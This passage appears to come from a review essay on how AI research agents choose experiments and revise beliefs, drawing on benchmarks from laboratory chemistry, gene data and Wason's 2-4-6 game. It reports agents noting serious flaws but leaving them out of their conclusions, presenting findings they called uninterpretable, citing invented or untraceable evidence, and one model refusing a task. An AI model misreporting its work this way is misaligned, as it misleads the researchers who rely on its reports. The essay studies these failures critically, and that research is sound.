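Even a perfect graph would describe only what the agent wrote. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares the written steps of reasoning models to the noises someone makes while pretending to exercise on the phone with a fitness trainer, who can't tell whether the person did any crunches. Science News reports that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still reach correct answers. An agent in this study may use a result without mentioning it, or mention a result that has no effect on its answer. Researchers can test this more directly by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes.

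Many of the unrevised beliefs may also have been correct, since Ríos-García and colleagues counted the patterns whether or not the final answer was right. This probably explains some of the 71%, especially in workflows that went smoothly. It can't explain much in the ion task, where GPT-4o was wrong at least 94% of the time. But an agent that never revises a wrong belief hasn't necessarily resisted evidence. If it tests for silver only with chloride, it may never get a result that contradicts it. Such an agent goes wrong in choosing its tests, whereas the agent with the isopropyl ester went wrong after getting the refuting result.

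### Model or scaffold

The study ran on LamaLab's *Corral*, a software framework that keeps agents separate from the simulated laboratories. Every combination of model and scaffold gets the same tools, so researchers can change the model or the scaffold while holding the other fixed. The study used two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in a single stream of text. In structured tool calling, the model writes its requests in a format that the provider's software reads directly.

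To compare the effects of model and scaffold, Ríos-García and colleagues first asked each model multiple-choice questions about each domain, some testing knowledge and others testing reasoning. They estimated each model's ability in each domain from its answers, using a method from educational testing that accounts for question difficulty. They then fitted a statistical model to predict how often agents would succeed at the full tasks.

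Estimated reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance in task success that the statistical model explained. The domain and level of the task accounted for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5%, and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions for 0.1%. These figures don't measure what makes an agent revise a belief, although the paper's abstract cites them as evidence about both performance and behaviour.

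The 1.5% is also an average across models. The statistical model gives each scaffold a single effect, so it can't represent a scaffold that matters a great deal for one model and not at all for another. When agents built catalyst surfaces, for example, GPT-OSS-120B went from 0% success with ReAct to 100% with structured tool calling, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% with both. In the easiest synthesis-planning tasks, GPT-OSS-120B went from 5% to 78%.

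Formatting errors probably explain much of this. GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed responses in 41% of its traces, and missing tags in ReAct's text format were among the most common errors. Fixing the format wouldn't necessarily make the agent better at science. But the scaffold also affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely made such errors. It solved the middle level of the ion task in 46% of runs with ReAct and 22% with structured tool calling.

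Experts annotated 773 traces by hand, covering GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with both scaffolds. These annotations are the researchers' best data on whether the scaffold changes how agents handle evidence, because the graphs cover only ReAct traces. For most of the behaviours the experts marked, the difference between models was larger than the difference between scaffolds. Planning was an exception. The experts marked 240 explicit plans in Claude Sonnet 4.5's ReAct traces but only 34 in its tool-calling traces. ReAct prompts the model to write down its thoughts, so it may have changed only how much planning was visible.

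More elaborate scaffolds might have a larger effect. LamaLab offers scaffolds that make an agent plan or reflect, but the study didn't test them. In Alderete and colleagues' blicket experiments, a scaffold with fixed stages improved how agents investigated.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, gives some support to the other side. Its agent, Albert, has separate roles for proposing hypotheses and experiments, choosing which hypothesis to test, and running the experiment. In a search for the best mixture of 40 compounds, letting Albert write its own code or remember strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little. Writing code sometimes produced a useful search program and sometimes led to long debugging sessions.

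The evidence suggests that, among simple scaffolds, an agent's success usually depends more on the model than on the scaffold, provided the model can use the scaffold's format. It is not yet known whether a better scaffold could make an agent revise its beliefs more readily.

### Starting from another run's steps

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better if they started partway through a successful run. They selected tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time and saved traces of successes and failures. A new agent then started with either the first one or two steps of an old run, or all but the last one or two. The program repeated the old tool calls in the laboratory, so the agent continued from the state the earlier run had reached. The researchers ran 15 trials per condition.

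When the task was to train a machine learning model to predict a property of materials, giving agents one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise their success rate. In the ion, spectroscopy and synthesis-planning tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run.

The researchers see this as evidence that better context can't repair poor reasoning in hypothesis-driven tasks. But the first two steps of an ion run may only look up the possible ions and the available reagents, which an agent would do anyway, so being given those steps helps it little. By the end of a successful run, the agent has most of the useful results and perhaps the right hypothesis. The experiment can't show which of these helped. It measured only success, so it doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the bad reasoning patterns persist when agents receive nearly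 complete successful runs.

Agents given nearly all of a failed run in the ion or spectroscopy task succeeded at most 12% of the time. This fits the view that agents struggle to abandon a mistaken line of thought. In the ion task, though, the earlier steps had also used up some of the sample, so even an agent that noticed the mistake might not have been able to run the test it needed. It would be useful to restore the sample and give a new agent the failed run's results without its reasoning. If that agent did much better, the inherited hypothesis would be a more likely cause of the failures.

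### Claude Opus 5.5 and human researchers

ARIA also tested newer models by putting Albert in five virtual worlds, each with about five invented laws. Scores rose sharply over the six months to June 2026. GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five. But ARIA kept the best of three runs and didn't penalise wrong laws, so an agent could score well while making many untested claims.

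In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well models and people choose experiments. They built eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as improving training data or fine-tuning a model. In a sample task that they published but didn't use, the researcher must select 500 million tokens of text from a pool of 5 billion to train a small model that predicts text in nine languages as well as possible.

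The design separates choosing experiments from writing code. The model or person under test acts as the Researcher, who describes each experiment in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them. The Researcher decides what to do next. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and to one experiment at a time.

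Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier measures how efficiently it used its experiments relative to that baseline. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven of the eight tasks. It refused the other one. Its final results improved on a weak starting solution only 1.14 times as much as the experts' did, so its main advantage was reaching a good result sooner. An earlier version of GPT-4o than the one in the laboratory study had a multiplier of 0.06.

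Predicting results is useful because it lets a researcher skip experiments that would reveal little. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

The multiplier also depends on how long a model reasons. Claude Opus 5.0's was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. In another version, the scaffold prevented the model from idling between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model then often wrote numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier was about 1.4 times as high as at the highest ordinary setting, but the estimate was uncertain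 enough that there may have been no real improvement.

### Choosing good experiments while handling refutation badly

The two studies are easiest to reconcile if Claude Opus 5.5 is better than the older models at both choosing tests and revising beliefs. Nobody has published graphs of its reasoning in the ion task, so the older models' rates can't establish how it handles refutation. But a model can also be better at choosing tests than at revising beliefs, or the reverse, and there are signs of this in TasteVal.

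Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. Training the same model twice can give slightly different scores. The strongest human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and then ignored any single improvement that was smaller. Claude Fable 5.1, which also had an estimated multiplier above 1, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

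Suppose a researcher tries ten changes that do nothing. If the random variation follows a normal distribution, the best of the ten will on average look about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical run. A researcher who hasn't measured the variation may conclude that this change works. In TasteVal, keeping a useless change may often do little harm to the final score, but reporting in a scientific paper that the change works would be a false finding.

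TasteVal also makes it easier than the ion task does to abandon a bad idea. Each submission gets a score, so when an idea scores lower than the best solution so far, the Researcher can go back to that solution without working out why the idea failed. It can do this even if its theory of why the best solution works is wrong. In the ion task, the agent gets no score showing that lead is a better answer than silver. It has to realise that a precipitate that won't dissolve contradicts its hypothesis, and then change its answer.

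Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method and the validation data in four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. But the results suggest that the higher multipliers depended partly on having a clear score. Without one, the models usually built their own evaluation data. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly took it from its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly.

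TasteVal compares models with people, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues compare agents with an ideal of scientific reasoning and didn't make graphs of human chemists doing the same tasks. Chemists also leave some results unused and sometimes explain away a contradiction, so a model could use experiments more efficiently than they do and still fall well short of the ideal. To find out whether agents handle refutation worse than people, researchers would need to give both the same unknown solutions and count how often each changes its answer after a contradictory result.

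## What agents do when the evidence is removed, reversed or unwelcome

An agent can choose a good test and still misread the result, or read it correctly and then report something else. Most of the laboratory traces contained some unused evidence, but researchers couldn't tell from the traces which results affected an agent's answer. They can test this by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes.

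### Three edits to the same data

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) did this with 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark for AI scientists. The questions are about published studies that measured each gene's activity in thousands of individual cells. For each question, an agent gets the study's data files, writes code to analyse them and picks an answer. Zhang and Li ran three Claude models and two GPT-5.6 models three times each on every version of the data. They also ran one of the Claude models in a biomedical scaffold.

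One question is which of four genes the researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li chose a statistic in advance to show which answer the data support. For this question, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 has the highest value of the four. They then edited the data in three ways.

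| Edit | What it does in the PECAM1 question | Answer the data now support |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | shuffles the cells and genes, renames cells and donors | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawal | deletes PECAM1 | none |
| Reversal | swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 |

After each edit, the researchers recomputed the statistic to check that the edit had worked. They also passed every file, including the originals, through the same program, because during development one agent had discovered a swap from a file name left in a compressed file's header.

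The harmless edits show how much answers vary for reasons unrelated to the evidence. After these edits, the Claude agents gave the same answer as on the original data 98% of the time, and two runs on the original data agreed just as often. If answers change much more than 2% of the time after evidence is withdrawn or reversed, the change in evidence is probably the cause.

### When the decisive data are missing

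The Claude agents scored 95% with the original data and 83% with no data, so they could answer most of the questions from what they already knew. After Zhang and Li withdrew the decisive evidence, the agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit.

The agents had usually noticed that something was wrong. Their average reported confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100, and they still claimed full support from the data in only 16% of runs. But they said the data couldn't settle the question in just 35% of runs, and in 84% of those they gave the original answer anyway. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that PECAM1 wasn't in the dataset's gene list and then chose it as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting, meaning that the agent observes that evidence is missing but its answer doesn't reflect this.

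Choosing PECAM1 here is still reasonable. The other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, so a biologist could rule them out and reach the same answer without any data on PECAM1. The agents also had to pick one of the four options. They could report their doubts in a separate field, but that field did not affect the benchmark's score.

To test how much the answer format mattered, Zhang and Li added a fifth option, that the data were insufficient. The Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs when the evidence was missing and never when the data were intact. With the evidence missing, their credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. On one question, Claude Sonnet 5 had reported that the gene TMPRSS2 was absent but answered from prior knowledge. Given the same data and the new option, it declined to answer. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from the answer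 format, but the agents still committed to an answer that the data didn't support in over 40% of runs.

### When keeping the original answer is reasonable

Reversing the evidence is a harder test because the data then support a different listed option. The Claude agents switched to that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. On the PECAM1 question, all the agents combined kept PECAM1 in 11 of 16 runs and switched to PAX7 in the other five.

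It isn't obvious that the five were right. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a one in a million chance that PAX7 marks endothelial cells and PECAM1 doesn't, and a one in a thousand chance that somebody has mixed up two columns in the file. Either would explain the data, so the mix-up is about a thousand times as likely. The biologist should keep PECAM1 and report a suspected error. That suspicion would be correct, because Zhang and Li swapped the values themselves. The question also asks which gene the researchers used, and editing the data doesn't change that.

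Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but they give reasons to doubt that this explains the agents' behaviour. In most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, whereas a biologist who suspected a mix-up would presumably say so. The agents were also only slightly more likely to follow reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cell types, and followed 67% of these.

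In the main test, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, in both the data and the questions. The numbers stayed the same, but an agent could no longer use what it knew about genes such as PECAM1. The table gives the results for the Claude agents.

| | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original data | 94% | 91% |
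| Accuracy with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Credit for the original answer after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Followed the reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Credit for the original answer after reversal | 36% | 4% |

The agents could analyse the reversed data and did so almost every time when the gene names were hidden. When they could see the names, they often answered from prior knowledge instead. But a careful biologist might do the same, because only someone who recognises the genes has reason to suspect a mix-up. The experiment therefore shows that prior knowledge competes with the data, but not that the agents gave that knowledge too much weight. Their failure to mention some conflicts between the two is better evidence of a fault.

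The gene RHO is active in the rods of the eye, but in one run the edited data showed it as far more active in the cones. Claude Sonnet 5 reported this, wrote that the RHO column looked mis-annotated, and answered rods "from known biology, not from the RHO data". Its diagnosis was close to the truth, and it disclosed what it had done. Zhang and Li object that agents apply this kind of doubt only to evidence that contradicts the expected answer. Someone who checks the labels only after an unwelcome result will catch the errors that count against a hypothesis and miss those that favour it. Over many experiments this produces a bias, even if each doubt is reasonable on its own.

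Zhang and Li also combine the tests into a single score, which counts a correct answer only if the agent follows the reversal and responds to the withdrawal, either by changing its answer or by saying that the data can't settle the question. On this score the Claude agents fall from 95% to 41%. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the three, scores highest, at 56%, and Sonnet 5, which answered every question correctly on the original data, scores lowest, at 31%. The score treats every refusal to follow reversed data as a failure, so it measures how closely an agent's answers depend on its files and not how well it reasons. Part of Haiku's lead comes from changing its answer after a withdrawal without mentioning the missing evidence.

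### Planted defects and sound data

Agents should follow the data only when the data are sound. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can judge this. They gave eight models 203 life-science tasks at three levels: checking a dataset, carrying out an analysis, and proposing a hypothesis from a file of evidence. The models earned perfect scores in 60.8% of evaluations for checking datasets, 34.2% for analyses and 0.6% for hypotheses.

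At the first level, many of the datasets had planted defects. In single-cell data, for example, stray RNA from burst cells can make a gene look active in cells that don't use it. Other datasets were clean controls with the same instructions. The controls are needed to reveal false alarms, because an agent that objected to every dataset would catch every defect.

The models accepted the clean datasets in only 19 of 64 evaluations, about 30%. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the defective datasets, with 91 out of 100, but accepted just one of its eight clean ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 84 on the defective datasets and accepted five of the eight clean ones. Eight clean datasets per model are too few to rank the models precisely. They were also real public datasets, which are rarely perfect, so some of the models' objections may have been fair. Even so, a high score on defective datasets doesn't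 show that a model can tell good data from bad.

An agent may reject sound results whether or not they fit its expectations, so needless rejection alone doesn't show confirmation bias. The third level tests for bias more directly. Huang and colleagues first asked each model what it expected to find, then showed it evidence that contradicted this. Some of the surprising results were already in the data. They created others by altering a well-known relationship, such as the direction of a gene's effect on a trait, and recalculating the statistics to match.

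Kimi K3 followed the evidence and proposed a hypothesis in 92.3% of these cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 62%. GPT-6 Astra always declined to propose a hypothesis, even the one it had originally expected. Both extremes show poor judgment, because an agent that almost always follows surprising evidence will sometimes build on an error, and one that never does can't discover anything it didn't expect. However, Astra did follow evidence that conflicted with its expectations in a separate set of tasks on nuclear decay, so its caution seems to depend on the subject.

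### Noticing a problem and changing the conclusion

The second level of DISCERN measures whether an agent that recognises a problem takes it into account in its conclusion. One task involves H3K27me3, a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA. The agent uses a program to find the regions of the genome where the mark is common. The program's default setting looks for narrow peaks, but this mark covers broad stretches. With that setting, the program runs without an error and returns a list that looks complete, but it splits up the broad regions and underestimates their total length. An agent that notices this should change the setting or, if it can't, report that the total is too low.

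Huang and colleagues graded models separately on recognising the problem and on drawing a suitably limited conclusion. Models got full marks for recognition in 425 evaluations, but in 126 of these (29.6%) they got only half marks for the conclusion. The share ranged from 19.4% for Claude Opus 5 to 37.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The problem looks much worse in longer projects. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of model and scaffold, 800 runs in all. They based most of the tasks on published papers and withheld the papers' findings. Each agent had to plan a study, search the literature, run the study, write a report and review its own work. A judging agent then checked the logs, code, data and report from each run for 45 kinds of failure.

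The most common failure, in 660 runs (82.5%), was finding a serious flaw during the review and not fixing it. In 486 runs (60.8%), the agent acknowledged evidence against its claim but ignored it in the conclusion.

In one run, the agent compared models for forecasting the load on a building's heating and cooling system. It reported that a simple, interpretable model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the network had barely learned anything. Its R², the share of the variation it explained, was 0.076, and the agent noted that values above 0.6 are typical. In its own review, the agent wrote that the network was "almost certainly broken" and that the headline finding was "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or compared the simple model with a forecast that repeats the last value, but it did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

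The agent in this run read its evidence correctly, so better advice on interpreting results wouldn't have helped. The failure came afterwards, when the review had no effect on the report.

Two features of the study probably make such failures look more common than they are. The published prompt told agents to add a review to the finished report, naming the weakest point in the argument. It asked them to hedge the conclusion if the evidence was weak, but didn't tell them to revise the report. An agent that followed these instructions exactly would always name a weakness and could easily leave it uncorrected. The agent would still be wrong to lead with a finding it had called uninterpretable, but a less serious weakness may have needed only a mention.

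An automatic checker also normally rejected any analysis in which the judging agent listed fewer than 28 problems, and sent the judge back to find more. This quota probably led the judge to include some doubtful problems. On a sample of 50 runs, the judge's labels agreed well with those of human experts (Cohen's kappa of 0.75), but the experts worked from the same rubric. Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for individual failures, and they treat labels that depend on judging an agent's reasoning as less reliable.

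### Confirmation bias that protects a negative result

Fei and colleagues also have a category for confirmation bias, which they define as focusing on favourable data while ignoring failed checks and contrary evidence. The judge found it in 258 of the 800 runs (32.2%) and found a qualified form in another 162. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest count, 42 of its 100 runs, and GPT-5 mini had the lowest, 24. GPT-5 mini's low count doesn't necessarily mean it treated evidence fairly, since it also had the most runs with invented or untraceable evidence, 61.

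This category overlaps with the previous ones. In the published example of confirmation bias, the agent mentioned the contrary evidence and then argued it away. DeepSeek V4 Pro was studying slip detection and tested several classifiers on synthetic data it had generated. None exceeded 85% accuracy, and the agent reported that its hypothesis was refuted.

In a section on alternative explanations, the agent asked whether its synthetic data might be harder to classify than real data, which would make the classifiers look worse than they are. It answered, "This is plausible." It was right to ask, because accuracy had been 100% in an earlier version with much stronger slip signals. The final version used weak signals and a lot of noise, so the refutation depended on how difficult the agent had made the data.

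The agent nevertheless kept the headline "refuted" and dismissed the possibility with three arguments that didn't address it. It pointed to a pattern in the results that followed from the way it had built the data. It cited the 100% accuracy in a condition without any touch, but that condition couldn't show whether the slips were realistically difficult. It also compared two classifiers in a way that had no bearing on the question. It could have varied the strength of the slips to see where accuracy fell below 85%, and then checked which strengths occur in real recordings.

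This agent accepted the evidence against its hypothesis too easily, and by the time it wrote the discussion, it was defending the belief that the hypothesis had failed. It needed to test that refutation. The usual advice for avoiding confirmation bias, to look for evidence against the hypothesis, would have pushed it further in the wrong direction.

The example can't show why the agent behaved this way. The agent may have weakened the signals to make them more realistic, and the judging agent's account of its motives is an interpretation. The prompt also required every agent to name an alternative explanation and say why it had or hadn't ruled it out. Writing a paragraph that rules out an explanation is easier than running another experiment, and the prompt accepted either. So the requirement led the agent to name the right alternative but not to test it.

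### Checks that a wrong result would pass

Some agents run further checks, but choose ones that can't reveal the error. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold on 98 tasks from real laboratory work, and the best average score was 57 out of 100. In the failed runs they reviewed, agents often checked whether the code ran and the files existed, but not whether the results were scientifically plausible. They present these cases as illustrations and don't estimate how often this happens.

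In one task, the agent simulated a chemical reaction and ran a convergence check, which means making the calculation more precise in steps to see whether the answer settles down. The agent changed several settings and got nearly identical answers each time. This could mean that the answer had settled or that the settings had no effect on the calculation, and the agent didn't rule out the second explanation. It could have tried a setting so coarse that the answer should be wrong. If the answer still hadn't changed, that would have shown the check was worthless.

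In another task, agents worked out a crystal's structure from X-ray measurements. If the structure is chemically impossible or fits the measurements badly, an early choice, such as the crystal's assumed symmetry, was usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often took a program running without errors as a sign of progress, and kept refining a structure they should have abandoned.

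## Prompts and training that change which tests a model runs

Many of the models playing Wason's game never ran the test that would have refuted their guess. Psychologists have tried for decades to get people to choose better tests in the same game. Jhaveri and colleagues turned two of these methods into prompts, then trained models to test as if they had been given one of the prompts.

### Looking for two rules instead of one

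Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) told people playing the 2-4-6 game to look for evidence against their hypothesis. The participants readily changed their tests but didn't find the rule any more efficiently. Giving the instruction only after people had formed a strong hypothesis didn't help either. Teaching them to consider several hypotheses at every step made them do worse. A similar approach helped models in GX-Chen and colleagues' blicket game, but there a program kept the list of hypotheses and checked it against the results.

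Later experiments with such instructions had conflicting results. In *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, people told to disconfirm solved the game significantly more often than others. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses*, found no significant benefit when the hidden rule was "three different numbers". Participants proposed more triples that broke their hypothesis, but they couldn't get the contrary evidence they needed. Under this rule, only a triple with a repeated number, such as 4-4-7, gets a "no".

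Tweney and colleagues found that people succeeded much more often when asked to find two rules, called Dax and Med. Participants were told that 2-4-6 was a Dax triple, and the experimenter answered "Dax" or "Med" to each new triple instead of "yes" or "no". Dax was Wason's rule of increasing numbers and Med covered every other triple, so the answers gave the same information as "yes" and "no". Gale and Ball (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, put the usual success rate at about 20% for one rule and over 60% for two. They got the same benefit when they called the rules "fits" and "does not fit", so the neutral names aren't essential. With "three different numbers" as the Dax rule, Gorman and colleagues saw success rise from 21% to 88%.

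Klayman and Ha point out that people looking for two rules ran even fewer negative tests than people looking for one, which suggests that too few negative tests were not the whole problem. Participants treated Dax and Med as separate hypotheses and ran positive tests of each. Suppose someone thinks that Dax triples go up by equal steps and Med triples go up by unequal steps. She tries 2-4-7 as an example of Med and hears "Dax", which refutes both guesses. If she had been thinking only about the Dax rule, 2-4-7 would have been a negative test. With a Med rule to look for, she can find the refuting result by looking for examples of a rule, as people naturally do.

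However, many people seem to have solved the game in another way. Gale and Ball (2005), in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, gave 43 students an example of each rule, ten tests and a single guess at the two rules. Of the 23 students whose Med example was 6-4-2, 17 found the Dax rule, compared with only 4 of the 20 whose example was 4-4-4. All 21 successful students had tested at least one descending triple, which ten of the others had not. But the successful students together tried only about 15 rising triples with unequal steps, so at least six of them must have announced "ascending" without ruling out "rising by equal steps".

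A descending triple can't refute "rising by equal steps", because that hypothesis also predicts that the triple will be Med. Testing one probably helps by drawing attention to the direction of the numbers, which suggests a better hypothesis. It may also be partly a sign of success, since someone who already suspects that direction matters has a reason to test a descending triple.

### Thinking in opposites

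Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, taught people to examine one feature of the example at a time. The training used shapes to avoid giving hints about numbers. If all the shapes in the example have straight sides, the participant should try shapes with curved sides. A "yes" means straight sides don't matter. In the 2-4-6 game, a participant who notices that the numbers are even might try 3-5-7 and get a "yes", while one who notices that they rise might try 6-4-2 and get a "no".

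Of 60 people who received this training, 78% found the rule within three announcements, compared with 37% of 60 people without the training. Twenty-seven trained participants and three untrained participants were right on their first announcement. The trained participants took longer, and 95% of them tested at least one descending triple, compared with 60% of the untrained group.

The improvement might have come just from listing the example's features. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) checked this by adding a group that listed features and then tested triples that had them. Only 38% of this group succeeded. But its instructions led it towards positive tests, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do if they listed features and then tested however they liked. The group that used opposites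 ran fewer tests before each announcement than the untrained group, but its tests covered a wider range of features. The success rates of these two groups are identical to those in the 2023 paper, so the 2025 paper may not be an independent replication.

The method also needs features with natural opposites. "Even" has an obvious opposite, but "taken from the Fibonacci sequence" does not.

### The same methods as prompts

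Jhaveri and colleagues tried both methods on the eleven model configurations from their main experiment. With the two-rule prompt, the model states a Dax rule and a Med rule before each test, and the game answers "DAX" or "MED". With the opposites prompt, the model picks a feature of the example, then constructs and tests a triple that is opposite in that respect. This prompt also explains what each answer would mean and recommends tests that "both confirm and contradict" the current idea.

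Sample games in the paper show how each prompt can change a test. In the game described earlier, the hidden rule is "all even". The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal and tests 2-4-4. With the two-rule prompt, it also guesses that the second and third numbers of a Med triple are unequal. It tests 2-4-6, gets "DAX" and changes its Dax guess to "all three numbers are even". With the opposites prompt, it makes the equal numbers unequal and again tests 2-4-6. The correct answer is "yes", which refutes the guess, but the printed sample mistakenly gives "no".

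In the two-rule game, 2-4-6 is a positive test of the Med guess but a negative test of the Dax guess, so a model that tests its Med guess raises an I:C ratio based on the Dax guess. This may explain why the two-rule method raised the ratio in models, although psychologists saw fewer negative tests in people.

The table shows the average results.

| | Success rate | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|
| *Six configurations with thinking* | | |
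| Ordinary prompt | 42% | 0.30 |
| Opposites prompt | 55% | 0.46 |
| Two-rule prompt | 57% | 0.65 |
| *Five configurations without thinking* | | |
| Ordinary prompt | 19% | 0.44 |
| Opposites prompt | 25% | 0.50 |
| Two-rule prompt | 13% | 0.46 |

The paper's abstract reports an average rise in success from 42% to 56%, which matches the average over the two prompts for the thinking models alone. Without thinking, the opposites prompt raised success slightly, the two-rule prompt lowered it, and neither significantly changed the I:C ratio.

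Over half of the harm came before the models had tested anything. With thinking off, the five models solved 46 of their 400 episodes on their first guess under the ordinary prompt but 33 under the two-rule prompt. Having to state two rules in a fixed format apparently made it harder to state a good one. A model that writes only about a dozen words per turn also has little room to work out an opposite or compare two rules before choosing a test.

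The two-rule prompt helped the thinking models most with rules about signs, such as "all negative", on which they had done particularly badly. Together they solved 13 of 90 such episodes with the ordinary prompt, 23 with the opposites prompt and 65 with the two-rule prompt. But with rules about number properties, such as "all prime", the two-rule prompt lowered their total from 97 to 86 out of 150. The weak effect of the opposites prompt on sign rules is surprising, since signs have obvious opposites. This may be because a model must identify a feature before it can reverse it, and signs may be easy to miss.

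The prompts also made most of the thinking models write more. Qwen3-8B went from about 1,100 tokens per turn to 1,700 with the opposites prompt and 2,100 with the two-rule prompt, and the extra reasoning may account for some of its improvement. QwQ-32B, however, wrote less with the opposites prompt. Its I:C ratio barely changed, yet it solved 47 episodes instead of 40. That difference could be chance, but a prompt can help in ways that the ratio doesn't measure.

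### Training models to test without the prompt

A prompt has to be written for each task and included every time. Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make the behaviour permanent by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. They used the opposites method because the two-rule method changes the format of the answers.

First, a teacher model played 1,600 games of 45 tests each with the opposites prompt, which gave 72,000 examples. The researchers kept the turns on which the teacher chose a test, including its reasoning, and left out those on which it guessed the rule. They included games the teacher failed as well as games it solved. They then replaced the opposites prompt at the start of each game with the ordinary one and trained a student model to reproduce the teacher's responses word for word, so the student learned to respond to the ordinary prompt as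 the teacher had to the opposites prompt. Finally, the student played games with new rules and only the ordinary prompt.

| Student | Teacher | Success rate | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with opposites prompt | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B with ordinary prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B with opposites prompt | 59% | 0.38 |
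| Qwen3-32B | none | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B with opposites prompt | 64% | 0.33 |

After training, the 32B model did about as well as it had with the opposites prompt (61%). The 8B model also roughly matched its own prompted result, but its gain from copying itself was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

The 8B model's success rate doubled when it was trained to copy the larger model's ordinary turns, though its I:C ratio did not change significantly. Those turns had no instruction to think in opposites, but they included the larger model's reasoning, which may have taught the smaller model how to interpret earlier answers as well as how to choose the next test. Copying the larger model's turns with the opposites prompt added another 15 percentage points, so the prompt probably helped too.

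The new rules also closely resembled the training rules. The students trained on rules such as "ascending", "all even" and "all end with 6", and the test rules included "descending", "all odd" and "all end with 1". A student could have learned which features tend to matter in this game, and that knowledge would help it much less in other tasks.

### Transfer to blickets and mathematics

Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tried the trained models on two other tasks. In their version of the blicket game, the machine may require at least one blicket, all of them, or exactly one. After training on the number game, the 32B model's success rose from 57% to 77%, and its I:C ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. An opposites prompt written for the blicket game gave a higher success rate, 86%. The 8B model's success rose from 32% to 34% after training to copy itself and to 38% after training to copy the larger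 model with the opposites prompt. Neither change was significant, so the evidence for transfer to this task comes only from the 32B model.

The mathematics task used competition problems that the models often got wrong. When a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers told it so and asked it to try again, up to five times. On AIME 2025, the untrained 8B model eventually solved 33% of the 30 problems, and the one trained on its own opposites turns solved 60%, a difference of eight problems. On BeyondAIME, a second problem set, the trained model solved 40%, up from 30%. Both gains were narrowly significant. The 32B model improved from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on BeyondAIME, but neither difference was significant.

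Retrying a mathematics problem doesn't involve positive or negative tests, because the model learns that its answer is wrong without testing it. If the training helped here, it probably made the 8B model more willing to drop its first approach or better at finding another. Jhaveri and colleagues compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so any improvement might have come from extra practice at long reasoning about earlier mistakes rather than from thinking in opposites. Including a model trained on the same number of ordinary turns could have shown whether thinking in opposites mattered.

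### What the models may have learned

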